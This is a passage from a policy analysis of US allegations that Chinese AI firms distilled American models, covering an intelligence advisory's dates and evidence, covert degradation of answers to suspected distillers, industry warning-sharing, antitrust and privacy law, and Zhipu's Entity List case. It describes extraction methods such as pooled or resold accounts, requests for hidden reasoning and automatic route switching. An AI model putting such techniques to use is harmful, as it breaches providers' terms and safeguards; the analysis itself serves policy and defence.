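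Knowing about a campaign is also very different from ordering one, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out. SecureWorld adds that the agencies offer no direct evidence of state direction or coordination. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* went further than the agencies' phrase supports, reporting that Chinese leaders tacitly encourage the practice.

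By September, Chinese officials must have known at least what the Americans alleged, because Anthropic had published its charges in February and the State Department had reportedly written to Beijing in April. Saying that officials were aware was therefore hardly an accusation. The claim would matter much more if the agencies had evidence that officials knew in 2024 or 2025, while the companies were still hiding the campaigns from American developers.

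### Dates and models that do not fit

The agencies write that DeepSeek used the twelve listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. It later released new versions under both names, and a fair check of the agencies' claim has to include those versions.

| Model on the agencies' list | Release | Next release in the R1 or V3 series |
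|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, 26 December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, 26 December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3 update, 24 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
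| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names OpenAI used. They probably refer to GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025, although the first could be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024.

The later versions explain part of the mismatch in dates. DeepSeek could have used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for V3.2, and might just have had time to use GPT-5 for V3.1. But it could not have distilled either model by mid-2025, because outside customers did not yet have access to them. Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after R1's May update. The simplest explanation is that the agencies combined several campaigns in one paragraph and gave them too early an end date.

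The dates matter more for the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. Of the listed models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini were available in time to help build it, and none of them reasons at length before answering the way R1 does. OpenAI's o1 does, and a preview had been available since September 2024, but o1 is not on the list. The advisory therefore gives little support to the common suspicion that DeepSeek built the first R1 by copying an American reasoning model.

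MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. It lists Gemini 3 Pro among the models MiniMax supposedly used to improve M2, but MiniMax released M2 on 27 October 2025, three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. "M2" may also cover its successor, M2.1, which MiniMax released in December. StepFun's entry doesn't have this problem, because all nine models in it came out by the end of 2025.

Moonshot's list has fewer than the 18 American models CyberScoop counts. "Nano Banana" is the popular name for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which has its own entry, and "Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking" is Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched on. The list also includes GPT-3, but OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, well before the alleged campaign, so the agencies may have meant GPT-3.5.

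GPT-oss-20b is the strangest entry, because OpenAI has let anyone download its weights for free since August 2025. Its Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use and modification and does not forbid training on the model's outputs. Someone who runs the model on their own computers can therefore distil it without having an OpenAI account or breaking OpenAI's rules. Moonshot could have broken another company's terms by using a copy hosted by that company, but nothing in the entry indicates this.

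Most of these oddities would make sense if the agencies had obtained a menu or settings file from a company's internal platform. Such a file might well list one model under two names, include a free model and keep an obsolete one. It would show which models staff could query, but an investigator would need other evidence of which answers went into training. This is only a guess, but it fits the platform Kratsios described in July.

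These errors give little reason to doubt that DeepSeek and Moonshot extracted capabilities on a large scale, because Anthropic's account records support that charge independently of the agencies' lists. But the errors suggest that nobody checked the lists against the relevant dates before publication, which is worrying in a document that other governments and companies may rely on. If an official copied the DeepSeek paragraph into the grounds for a listing, the company's lawyers could easily challenge those grounds.

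### What the agencies show and what they withhold

Most of the published evidence consists of descriptions of the companies' methods. According to SecureWorld, the agencies match these methods to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and add four kinds of conduct that it doesn't yet include. One is buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them. For instance, StepFun allegedly pooled its employees' accounts and spread sessions across them. The agencies also describe software that strips identifying data from requests, and software that picks the cheapest route to each model.

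CISA defines a cybersecurity advisory as including "indicators of compromise", traces such as network addresses that other organisations can look for in their own logs. SecureWorld's long account mentions only patterns of behaviour, such as accounts with similar payment details or frequent switching between models. A developer can use these patterns to look for extraction, but they would not help an outsider check whether StepFun was responsible for a particular campaign.

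Several of the most specific details, including MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and DeepSeek's requests for the reasoning behind finished answers, had already appeared in Anthropic's February disclosure. The agencies probably add no independent evidence on these points.

Other details must have come from elsewhere. The agencies accuse StepFun of distilling four Claude models, but Anthropic did not include StepFun among the seven companies in its September report. The agencies also cover four American developers, and they say the Chinese companies have systems for checking whether a provider has tampered with its answers. A provider could hardly learn about those systems from its own logs, but intercepted messages, an informant or leaked files could have revealed them.

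The agencies could have made the document much more useful, without exposing a source, by labelling each claim as coming from a developer's report, their own investigation or both, and by giving a confidence level for each company. Readers could then have seen, for example, whether the case against StepFun rests on one complaint or several kinds of evidence.

### Beijing answers, and the companies do not

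In April the Chinese embassy dismissed the White House's claims as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. China's replies in September were longer but no more specific. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

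According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It accused Washington of a double standard and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies on this pretext. The US agencies had already conceded that distillation is legitimate in itself. They object to disguised accounts and broken terms of service, and the ministry's reported reply addresses neither.

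None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment. Their silence is poor evidence of guilt, because lawyers often advise it and a company can't easily rebut a charge that lacks dates, account names or counts. An advisory imposes no legal penalty, so the agencies had no duty to hear the companies before publishing. DeepSeek did answer an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when Nature reviewed its paper on R1. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-written text.

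The agencies called for a response that included allied nations, but only American agencies signed the advisory. In August 2025, agencies from twelve other countries had joined the United States in an advisory on Chinese hacking of telecommunications networks. The allies' absence this time may have had reasons other than disagreement, such as having no way to check the developers' logs or not wanting to quarrel with Beijing over American companies' terms of service.

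### How secret intelligence reaches a developer

If an agency intercepted a message in which a reseller offered Moonshot 5,000 Claude accounts, Anthropic would want to know which accounts they were, but the agency wouldn't want the reseller to discover that someone was reading its messages. The agency could pass on part of what it knew in several ways.

An agency can declassify information by removing whatever would reveal the source, and then publish the rest. The September advisory is marked TLP:CLEAR, which means recipients may share it with anyone. TLP stands for Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that set limits on sharing sensitive but unclassified information. Recipients may share TLP:GREEN material within their professional community, and TLP:AMBER material within their organisation and with clients who need it. TLP:RED material is for the individual recipients only. An agency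 could therefore send a developer a list of suspect accounts under TLP:AMBER without making it public.

When even a careful summary would expose the source, the agency can brief the developer's employees who hold security clearances. These briefings can include more detail, but the employees are less free to act on it. For example, a cleared executive may learn that a certain reseller works for Moonshot but be unable to tell the engineer who blocks accounts, unless the agency also supplies a version that the engineer may read.

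Two government centres handle much of this contact with industry. CISA runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which in January 2025 published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents. The NSA has had an AI Security Center since 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the NSA and several departments 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies", partly to protect their models from malicious distillation. These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, running joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and helping to secure data centres.

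The President also allowed agencies to help companies vet their personnel. Vetting could catch someone who plans to steal a model's weights, but it would do little against a reseller's customers and could mainly burden foreign-born researchers. In the same document, he told the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, and asked the State Department for a strategy to share findings with allies.

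These documents establish what the agencies may do, and the NSA's December statement and the CIA's reported briefings suggest that some intelligence is already reaching developers. The public documents describe no case in which a warning led a developer to find and ban accounts, so it is hard to judge how useful the channels are. The agencies said in September that developers, cloud companies and account resellers' platforms needed to compare activity with one another, but according to SecureWorld they did not specify who should organise this or what legal protection participants would have. Developers have held back from such comparisons partly because of competition law.

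A private warning has one advantage over a public accusation, which is that the developer can check it against its own records, while readers of a public advisory don't have those records. A developer that receives a tip about 5,000 accounts can check their prompts and payments before it acts, and tell the agency if the tip looks wrong.

### Giving suspects worse answers

The agencies recommend that American developers detect and stop suspicious activity, share intelligence across companies, and "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. The last recommendation is the most controversial. SecureWorld explains that, without telling the account holder, a provider might reduce the depth of the model's reasoning, give a different but still correct line of reasoning, or vary the style.

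The secrecy matters because a distiller that notices a block can switch to another route within minutes, and the agencies say that some do so automatically. If the distiller instead keeps receiving answers that are slightly worse, it may pay for them, train on them and discover the damage only when its new model performs worse than expected.

An ordinary customer given shallower reasoning may not discover it. A legal-services firm that opens ten accounts on a Monday and asks the same question about 20,000 contracts by Friday would show some of the signs the agencies tell providers to look for, including very high throughput and new accounts that reach maximum usage at once. If shallower reasoning raised the model's error rate from 2% to 4%, the firm would get 400 extra wrong answers. It wouldn't know it was under suspicion, so it would have no reason to appeal. The Next Web objects that providers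 would be doing this to users without having proved anything against them.

Distillers can also detect the change more easily than most customers. They can mix in problems whose answers they already know, or send the same problem through two resellers and compare the replies. The agencies report that Chinese companies have "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" for spotting such countermeasures. A small firm that trusts the model usually has no such checks, so it could keep getting bad answers long after the distiller had switched accounts.

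The three kinds of alteration should be treated differently. Changing an answer's style, or giving a different correct explanation, would do an innocent customer little harm, although it is unclear how much either would hinder a distiller. Reducing the depth of reasoning is riskier because it can make answers wrong. A provider could make only the first two changes while it investigates, then either ban the account openly or restore normal service. It could also record every alteration, so that a customer cleared of suspicion could learn which answers to redo and get a refund.

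The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes to the answers they receive. But some evaluators test models through ordinary accounts to see what the public gets. They send many repetitive prompts, much as a distiller does, so a provider that doesn't recognise them could weaken the answers they receive, and they could unknowingly publish results for a weakened model.

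Toner (2026) warned the Senate that some measures against distillation could backfire by making American companies less competitive. A business that suspects its provider of secretly giving it worse answers can switch to an open-weight model and run it on its own servers, where the developer can't alter the replies. Many of the best open-weight models come from the companies the agencies named.

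## Rival AI companies share warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

Distillers often query several American models at once, so each developer holds only part of the evidence. Developers share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect extraction.

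### What the members share

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in advanced models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The threats may include "potential threat actors", so one member can name a suspect to the others. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, which include profiling threat actors. The Forum says the sharing has already improved members' security, but gives no examples.

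Forum members have probably cooperated less against extraction than Bloomberg's headline suggests. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports congressional testimony by the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole. He said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. Both accounts can be true, since companies can exchange signs of extraction without agreeing on how to respond.

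The Forum also does not include Elon Musk's xAI or any start-ups. The September advisory lists xAI's Grok among the models DeepSeek allegedly used, so even if Forum members shared everything they knew, they would miss part of that campaign.

### Why one provider sees only part of a campaign

Suppose a distiller buys 1,200 accounts from one reseller, 400 with each of three American providers. The first provider notices that its 400 accounts share a payment card, but can't tell who is using it. The second sees the same card on a single account, whose traffic contains the user name of an engineer at a Chinese company. The third has traced a network address to the reseller. If the providers compare these clues, they can identify both the reseller and a likely customer.

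They can also wrongly accuse the engineer's employer of being behind all 1,200 accounts, a mistake none of them would have made alone. The link is weak because the reseller may have used that card for dozens of customers, and the engineer may have used only one account.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, has suggested sharing account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text. Two providers that receive the same prompt will compute the same hash, so they can find the match without showing each other the prompt. But distillers often send thousands of variations on a prompt, and changing a single word changes the hash, so hashes would catch only distillers who reuse exact prompts.

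Patterns of behaviour are harder for distillers to disguise, but innocent customers show them too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several extraction methods, such as having a model grade another model's answers and explain the grades, and notes that people also use all of these methods for benign reasons. For example, a university testing an automatic marking system might send very similar requests.

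Toner nonetheless prefers sharing threat intelligence to narrower measures against distillation, because sharing also helps developers deal with other threats. A reseller's network may serve scammers and hackers as well as distillers, so a warning about it can be useful even if the provider never learns who bought the answers.

### When a warning becomes a boycott

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A provider can normally drop a customer on its own, but the legal risk grows when competitors agree to drop the same customer.

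Two old Supreme Court cases show roughly where the law separates sharing information from organising a boycott. In 1925 the court allowed cement makers to exchange information about buyers who were obtaining cement by fraud, since each company remained free to decide how to use it. In 1941 it ruled against the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members refused to sell dresses to shops that stocked copies of their designs, which had no patent or copyright protection. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, kept a list of "red-carded" retailers, and ran tribunals with a right of appeal. The court held that the manufacturers could not organise a boycott even if the copying was unlawful.

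A joint blacklist of distillers would be uncomfortably similar to the Guild's list, because competitors would enforce it to protect outputs they may not own. Developers could reply that distillers use false identities, which the copyists in the fashion case did not need, and modern courts are more willing to consider the reasons for a joint refusal. But the safest course is still to do as the cement makers did, exchanging facts and deciding separately how to act on them.

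Just Security expects narrow exchanges of security information to survive the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs a practice's harm to competition against its benefits. Courts apply this test case by case, and company lawyers are cautious. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can review a proposal in advance, but a review often takes months. In late 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

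Some defences require developers to coordinate their actions as well as share information. For example, developers might agree to give only trusted partners access to new models at first, to delay distillers. If only one of two developers with comparable models does this, a distiller can use the other's model. But an agreement among competitors to hold back a product can resemble an illegal restriction of output, even if the aim is security.

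Rivalry, as well as fear of antitrust law, may explain the companies' reluctance to share warnings. A developer that tells rivals which of its capabilities distillers want most may reveal something about its strengths. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports legal protection for sharing, said that with such protection companies "lose the excuse for staying silent".

### What companies may pass on about customers

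Privacy law may forbid an exchange that antitrust law permits. The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that offer communications services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' messages. It makes exceptions, such as when disclosure is necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property. It is unclear how far the Act covers conversations with an AI model.

The Act is less strict about account records, such as names and payment details. A provider it covers may give these to another company but generally may not volunteer them to the government. A developer might therefore be free to send a suspect's payment details to a competitor but not to volunteer them to the FBI. European data-protection law requires a legal ground for sharing personal data, and preventing fraud can be one.

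Prompts are the most sensitive material developers can share. If Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed their customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, sharing those prompts would spread the private conversations of people who never chose to use Claude. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, warned the Justice Department and the FTC that consumers can suffer when businesses combine data without adequate safeguards. Developers can avoid much of this risk by comparing payment details and network addresses first and disclosing prompts only when they have to.

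### The cybersecurity exemption

Companies that wanted to warn one another about hackers once faced a similar antitrust problem. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that technical data about threats differs greatly from information about prices or business plans. But their statement did not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

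Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging cyber threat indicators for cybersecurity purposes (6 U.S.C. § 1503). The Act authorises this sharing despite other laws, including privacy laws, but companies must first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

The Act is a poor fit for extraction. It defines a cybersecurity threat as, roughly, an action that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or its data. A distiller who asks questions and saves the answers does not break into a system. The Act also excludes conduct that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". Some campaigns might still qualify, because tricking a model into revealing its hidden reasoning arguably breaches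 confidentiality, and business customers' contracts aren't consumer terms. Just Security concludes that the Act does not cover AI-specific risks such as distillation. A court might disagree in particular cases, but a cautious lawyer would not rely on that.

The Act's future is also uncertain. By March 2026 Congress had let it lapse twice in five months, according to CNAS's *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026). It was due to expire again on 30 September, but Congress extended it to 11 December. DiMolfetta reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) that banks, utilities and other industries want it to last until 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in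 Senate stalemate* (2026). Matishak reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) that on 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would briefly extend the Act again.

### A safe harbour for AI developers

The Law Reform Institute, a group that drafts legislative proposals, asked the Justice Department and the FTC for a statement like the 2014 one, but covering distillation and other AI security risks. RAND and several other organisations made similar requests. The agencies were already seeking comments on new guidelines for competitors. By August they had issued no guidance on AI security, despite the April memo's promise to help companies coordinate, according to a Just Security article written by people who work with the Institute.

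The Institute also wants a statutory safe harbour, and it advised the sponsors of a bill that would create one. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced on 23 July, would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information in good faith about defined AI security risks. A company claiming the exemption would have to prove its good faith and show that security was essentially its only purpose. Recipients would need internal controls to limit other uses of the information. Google supports the bill.

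The bill has three weaknesses that matter for extraction:

- **Privacy.** It creates an exemption only from antitrust law, so a developer that shared customers' conversations could still break privacy law.
- **State control.** It covers distillation by China or by an entity that China owns, controls or directs. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies, and the September advisory said only that Beijing was likely aware of the campaigns. Another clause covers systematic querying that creates a substantial risk of certain other harms, such as help with a cyber weapon, but developers would have to show that risk.
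- **Boycotts.** The Office of Senator Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) states that the bill explicitly prohibits boycotts. In the text, however, that limit applies only to exchanges of information and assistance. A separate clause protects agreements "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, deployment or use of AI, provided the companies notify the Justice Department first.

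The sponsors probably meant the separate clause to cover joint delays in releasing models. But providers could argue that it also covers an agreement to refuse service to a suspected distiller, because that limits the "use" of AI. The notice to the Justice Department would be confidential, so the suspect might never learn of the agreement. Congress could rule out such agreements by applying the ban on boycotts to both clauses.

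The 2015 Act is also stricter because it does not protect exchanges of customer lists or information about future competitive plans. The new bill leaves both off its list of forbidden exchanges. Developers need to discuss some accounts and release dates to coordinate, but a narrow exception would be safer than dropping the limits altogether.

The IAPS memo more cautiously proposes that the government first study the legal barriers to cooperation. It asks Congress to add this study to the Model Theft bill, which would let developers report extraction to the Commerce Department. Starting with a study would take longer, but could address privacy as well as antitrust.

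Other proposals concern where companies would share warnings and what standards they would use. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, describes plans for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center that could include companies outside the Forum. It would be modelled on bodies through which banks, hospitals and other industries already exchange warnings about hackers. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director argues for strengthening existing channels, which he expects to be faster than building new institutions. The Forum is one of those channels, and a start-up that cannot join it would have good reason to prefer a new centre.

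In October two House members proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define these attacks and distinguish them from ordinary collaboration on open models. A common definition would help a provider interpret a rival's warning.

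The same bill would class every organisation headquartered in those four countries as an "entity of concern", whatever its conduct, and let NIST's director designate others. The standards would be voluntary, but a provider might well refuse to serve an organisation because it had been designated. A body that writes technical standards is also poorly placed to judge whether a particular company is guilty.

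### Private blacklists

A shared list of suspects can work as a blacklist even if nobody agrees to a boycott. Suppose each of three providers wrongly bans one innocent customer in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three ban a given innocent customer is one in a billion. If each provider automatically copies the others' bans, that chance rises to about three in 1,000. Real mistakes would overlap even without sharing, because the same odd traffic might look suspicious to all three, but copying would let any one provider's mistake cut a customer off from all of them.

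There is no public evidence that Forum members copy one another's bans. They may use a warning only to decide which accounts to investigate. The Forum says it designed its system to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it describes no way for a wrongly named customer to find out or object.

Blacklisting would harm some companies more than others. Anthropic already refuses to serve Chinese companies, so a Chinese developer on the list would lose little access it was entitled to. An American start-up whose product depends on Claude, GPT and Gemini could lose its business within days.

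The members also have a conflict of interest. Their terms forbid customers to train competing models, so a provider that enforces them must decide which of its customers are becoming competitors. A provider might honestly suspect a fast-growing coding start-up and also benefit from removing it. If members listed everyone who broke their terms, they might also have to list xAI, a direct American rival, given Musk's testimony about distilling OpenAI's models.

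### What happened when banks shared suspicions

Banks have exchanged warnings about customers for much longer. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets financial institutions share information about people and organisations they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing. An institution must notify the Treasury that it intends to take part, check that the recipient has done the same, and keep the information secure. It may use the information to decide whether to open or keep an account.

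In return, the law protects the institution from liability for sharing information and for not telling the customer. A bank that files a suspicious activity report with the government must not tell the customer about it. A customer can therefore lose an account without learning which bank raised the suspicion or why.

Banks drop customers over such suspicions. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2018 that 80% of banks near the Mexican border had recently closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. In 2023 the Treasury found that small money-transfer businesses and charities working abroad were among the customers most affected when banks avoided whole categories of risk. It identified profitability as the main factor, since a small customer may not earn a bank enough to justify the cost of checking it.

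Neither study measured how many closures followed a warning under section 314(b), so they can't show that sharing caused the problem. Banks also face heavy penalties for serving criminals, while AI developers face no comparable penalty for serving a distiller. But developers, like banks, have an incentive to drop a small customer when an investigation would cost more than the account is worth. A law that punished developers for failing to stop extraction would make that incentive much stronger.

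### Safeguards worth copying

Credit reporting is a better model for treating suspects fairly. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that turns down a consumer because of a credit report must tell the consumer and name the agency that supplied the report. The consumer can see the file and dispute it, and the agency normally has 30 days to investigate. The Act protects individuals rather than companies, but AI providers could adopt similar rules for both.

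| Safeguard | Existing model | Use by AI providers |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Section 314(b) | Share only with providers that have accepted the same rules |
| Removal of unrelated personal data | The 2015 Act | Exchange account and network indicators before any prompts |
| Internal controls | The safe-harbour bill | Keep warnings away from sales and product teams |
| Notice and dispute | Fair Credit Reporting Act | Tell banned customers that another provider's warning contributed, and investigate objections |

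Providers should also check a warning against their own records before acting on it. They would then copy fewer of each other's mistakes and make each decision independently, as in the cement case. If the provider that issued a warning later clears the customer, it should tell everyone who received the warning.

Providers have less reason than intelligence agencies to withhold notice for the sake of secrecy. A distiller whose account stops working already knows the provider has caught it, and a notice need not reveal how it was caught. Providers could delay the notice while they trace related accounts.

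Distillers might flood an appeals system with complaints from thousands of fake customers. Providers could require anyone who appeals to prove their identity, which would exclude a reseller's invented customers and be easy for a genuine business. Someone who doesn't work for any of the competing developers should then decide the appeal.

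## Zhipu on the US Entity List since January 2025

The Commerce Department added Zhipu, now called Z.AI, and nine related companies to the Entity List on 16 January 2025, four days before President Biden left office. Of the six companies in the September advisory, Zhipu is the only one known to have been on the list already, so its case is the best guide to how a listing affects an AI developer. Commerce didn't list Zhipu for distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the company had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

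### One sentence of reasons

The notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives a single reason for listing all ten companies: they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The notice names no weapon, military customer or date. Officials were a little more specific about an eleventh company, Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics. They said it was helping to develop lithography technology for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, which gives the company a specific project to dispute.

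On 15 January, the day before the listing took effect, Zhipu said in a statement reproduced by Geopolitechs that the decision lacked a factual basis and would not materially affect its business. Zhipu grew out of research at Tsinghua University, and MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) linked the listing to the company's closeness to the Chinese government. Neither the Tsinghua origins nor the closeness to the government shows what, if anything, Zhipu did for the military.

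The government may have had good evidence and kept it secret. A listing requires "specific and articulable facts", the same standard that American courts apply to brief police stops on the street, though a listing can last for years.

### How the committee votes

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Entity List and acts on the decisions of the End-User Review Committee. Commerce chairs the committee, and State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury also vote. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a majority can add a company, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote.

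Any member agency can propose a listing. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a reprint of the same regulation, describes the rest of the procedure. The committee votes within 30 days of the chair circulating a proposal, unless all the members agree to wait. An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a review board, and finally to the President.

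If Commerce, State and Energy want to remove Zhipu but Defense does not, and the Treasury takes no part, Zhipu stays on the list. But any of the three can appeal to higher bodies, which don't need to be unanimous. Defense's veto therefore holds only if none of the three cares enough to appeal. Zhipu cannot appeal to those bodies.

Congress exempted listings from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, so Zhipu had no formal chance to respond before the restrictions began. The only grace period was for goods already on their way to a port on 16 January, which suppliers had until 18 February to export under the old rules.

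A listed company can ask for removal under a rule that BIS (2008) added to the regulations. It sends its reasons and supporting information to the committee's chair, and the agencies vote under the same 30-day limit. If they refuse, the company cannot use the Commerce Department's ordinary appeals process, so it would have to go to court. According to BIS, the committee is also supposed to review the whole list every year, even if no company asks.

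BIS may remove a company from the Entity List if it has stopped the activity that led to its listing and is unlikely to resume it. This test is hard for Zhipu to meet because the activity is advanced AI research, which the company could hardly give up. Zhipu could try to show that it has no military ties, but it would have to guess which ties the agencies had in mind.

BIS sometimes removes organizations from the list for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In the same notice that listed Zhipu, it removed three Indian state bodies, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Center, after a review under the removal procedure. It said this would support closer energy cooperation with India and more secure supplies of critical minerals. A trade agreement between the United States and China might therefore help Zhipu more than a good legal argument would.

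Under its *License requirements that apply to entities*, BIS can also privately tell an individual supplier that it needs a licence to sell to a particular company. This protects intelligence sources better than a public listing, but the buyer may never learn why the supplier didn't fill its order.

### Whether extraction is a ground for listing

The regulation allows the committee to list a foreign company for activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, and gives five examples:

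- supporting terrorists;
- strengthening governments that the State Department has designated as sponsors of terrorism;
- dealing in conventional weapons against US interests;
- obstructing official checks on how a buyer uses American goods;
- conduct that creates a risk of breaking the export rules.

These examples don't include extraction, but they are only illustrative. They also don't include the reason Zhipu was listed, military modernisation through AI research. The committee could therefore list a company for extraction without a change in the law, if it explained how the extraction harmed national security.

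A breach of OpenAI's terms of service alone would be a weak explanation, since companies often break each other's contracts. The committee's case would be stronger if it could show that a distilled model had helped the Chinese military, or had given hackers abilities that the original model's safeguards would have blocked. Some of the other accusations fit the regulation more easily. If Moonshot obtained advanced Nvidia servers in breach of the export rules, as the White House implied in July, the committee could cite the fifth example without mentioning distillation.

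The regulation also covers those who act on a listed company's behalf, so the committee could list a foreign account reseller. It cannot list a US person, so an American reseller that supplied the same accounts would require a different legal response.

### What the listing reaches

Some entries on the Entity List cover only certain goods, as BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025) explains. Zhipu's covers everything "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. That includes goods in the United States, American goods anywhere in the world, and some foreign goods made with American parts or technology. Suppliers need a licence to provide Zhipu with any of these, and officials refuse applications by default.

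| What is supplied | Effect of Zhipu's listing | Other restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers covered by US export rules | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | Advanced chips already need a licence for any company based in China |
| Unpublished American software or technology | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | Some of it needs a licence for China anyway |
| Answers from an American model online | Generally none | The provider's own terms and country limits |
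| Rented computing power abroad | Generally none | Since November 2026, a licence for large amounts, for any company based in China |
| Zhipu's models, supplied to others | No ban on buying or downloading them | Separate rules may bind government buyers |

The listing initially added little to the restrictions on Zhipu's access to the most advanced chips, because its unlisted Chinese competitors needed licences too. The difference grew in January 2026, when Commerce began to consider Chinese orders for some advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case. Unlisted companies then had some prospect of a licence, while Zhipu still faced a presumption of denial. The listing also covers ordinary goods that Zhipu's competitors can buy freely, such as basic servers and networking equipment.

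Zhipu can still use open-source software and open-weight models from the United States, because the export rules generally don't apply to published code. An American company would need a licence to send Zhipu an unpublished program. The rules briefly had a category for the weights of certain closed models, but BIS abolished it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

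The gap that matters most for distillation is online access to models. In a 2009 opinion, BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export rules. BIS (2014) returned to the subject when a company asked about programs that customers use online without downloading them. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), summarises the bureau's long-standing view that a company exports nothing by letting foreigners use its software on an American server, so long as they can't download it and don't receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

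On that view, OpenAI generally needs no export licence to answer Zhipu's questions. A government lawyer might argue that some answers contain controlled technology, such as an unpublished method for making chips. That argument would be weak for the worked maths and coding answers that distillers mostly want. The main obstacles for Zhipu are OpenAI's terms and country limits, which also apply to unlisted Chinese companies.

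BIS's November 2026 rule on computing power rented abroad, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China. BIS defines this as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

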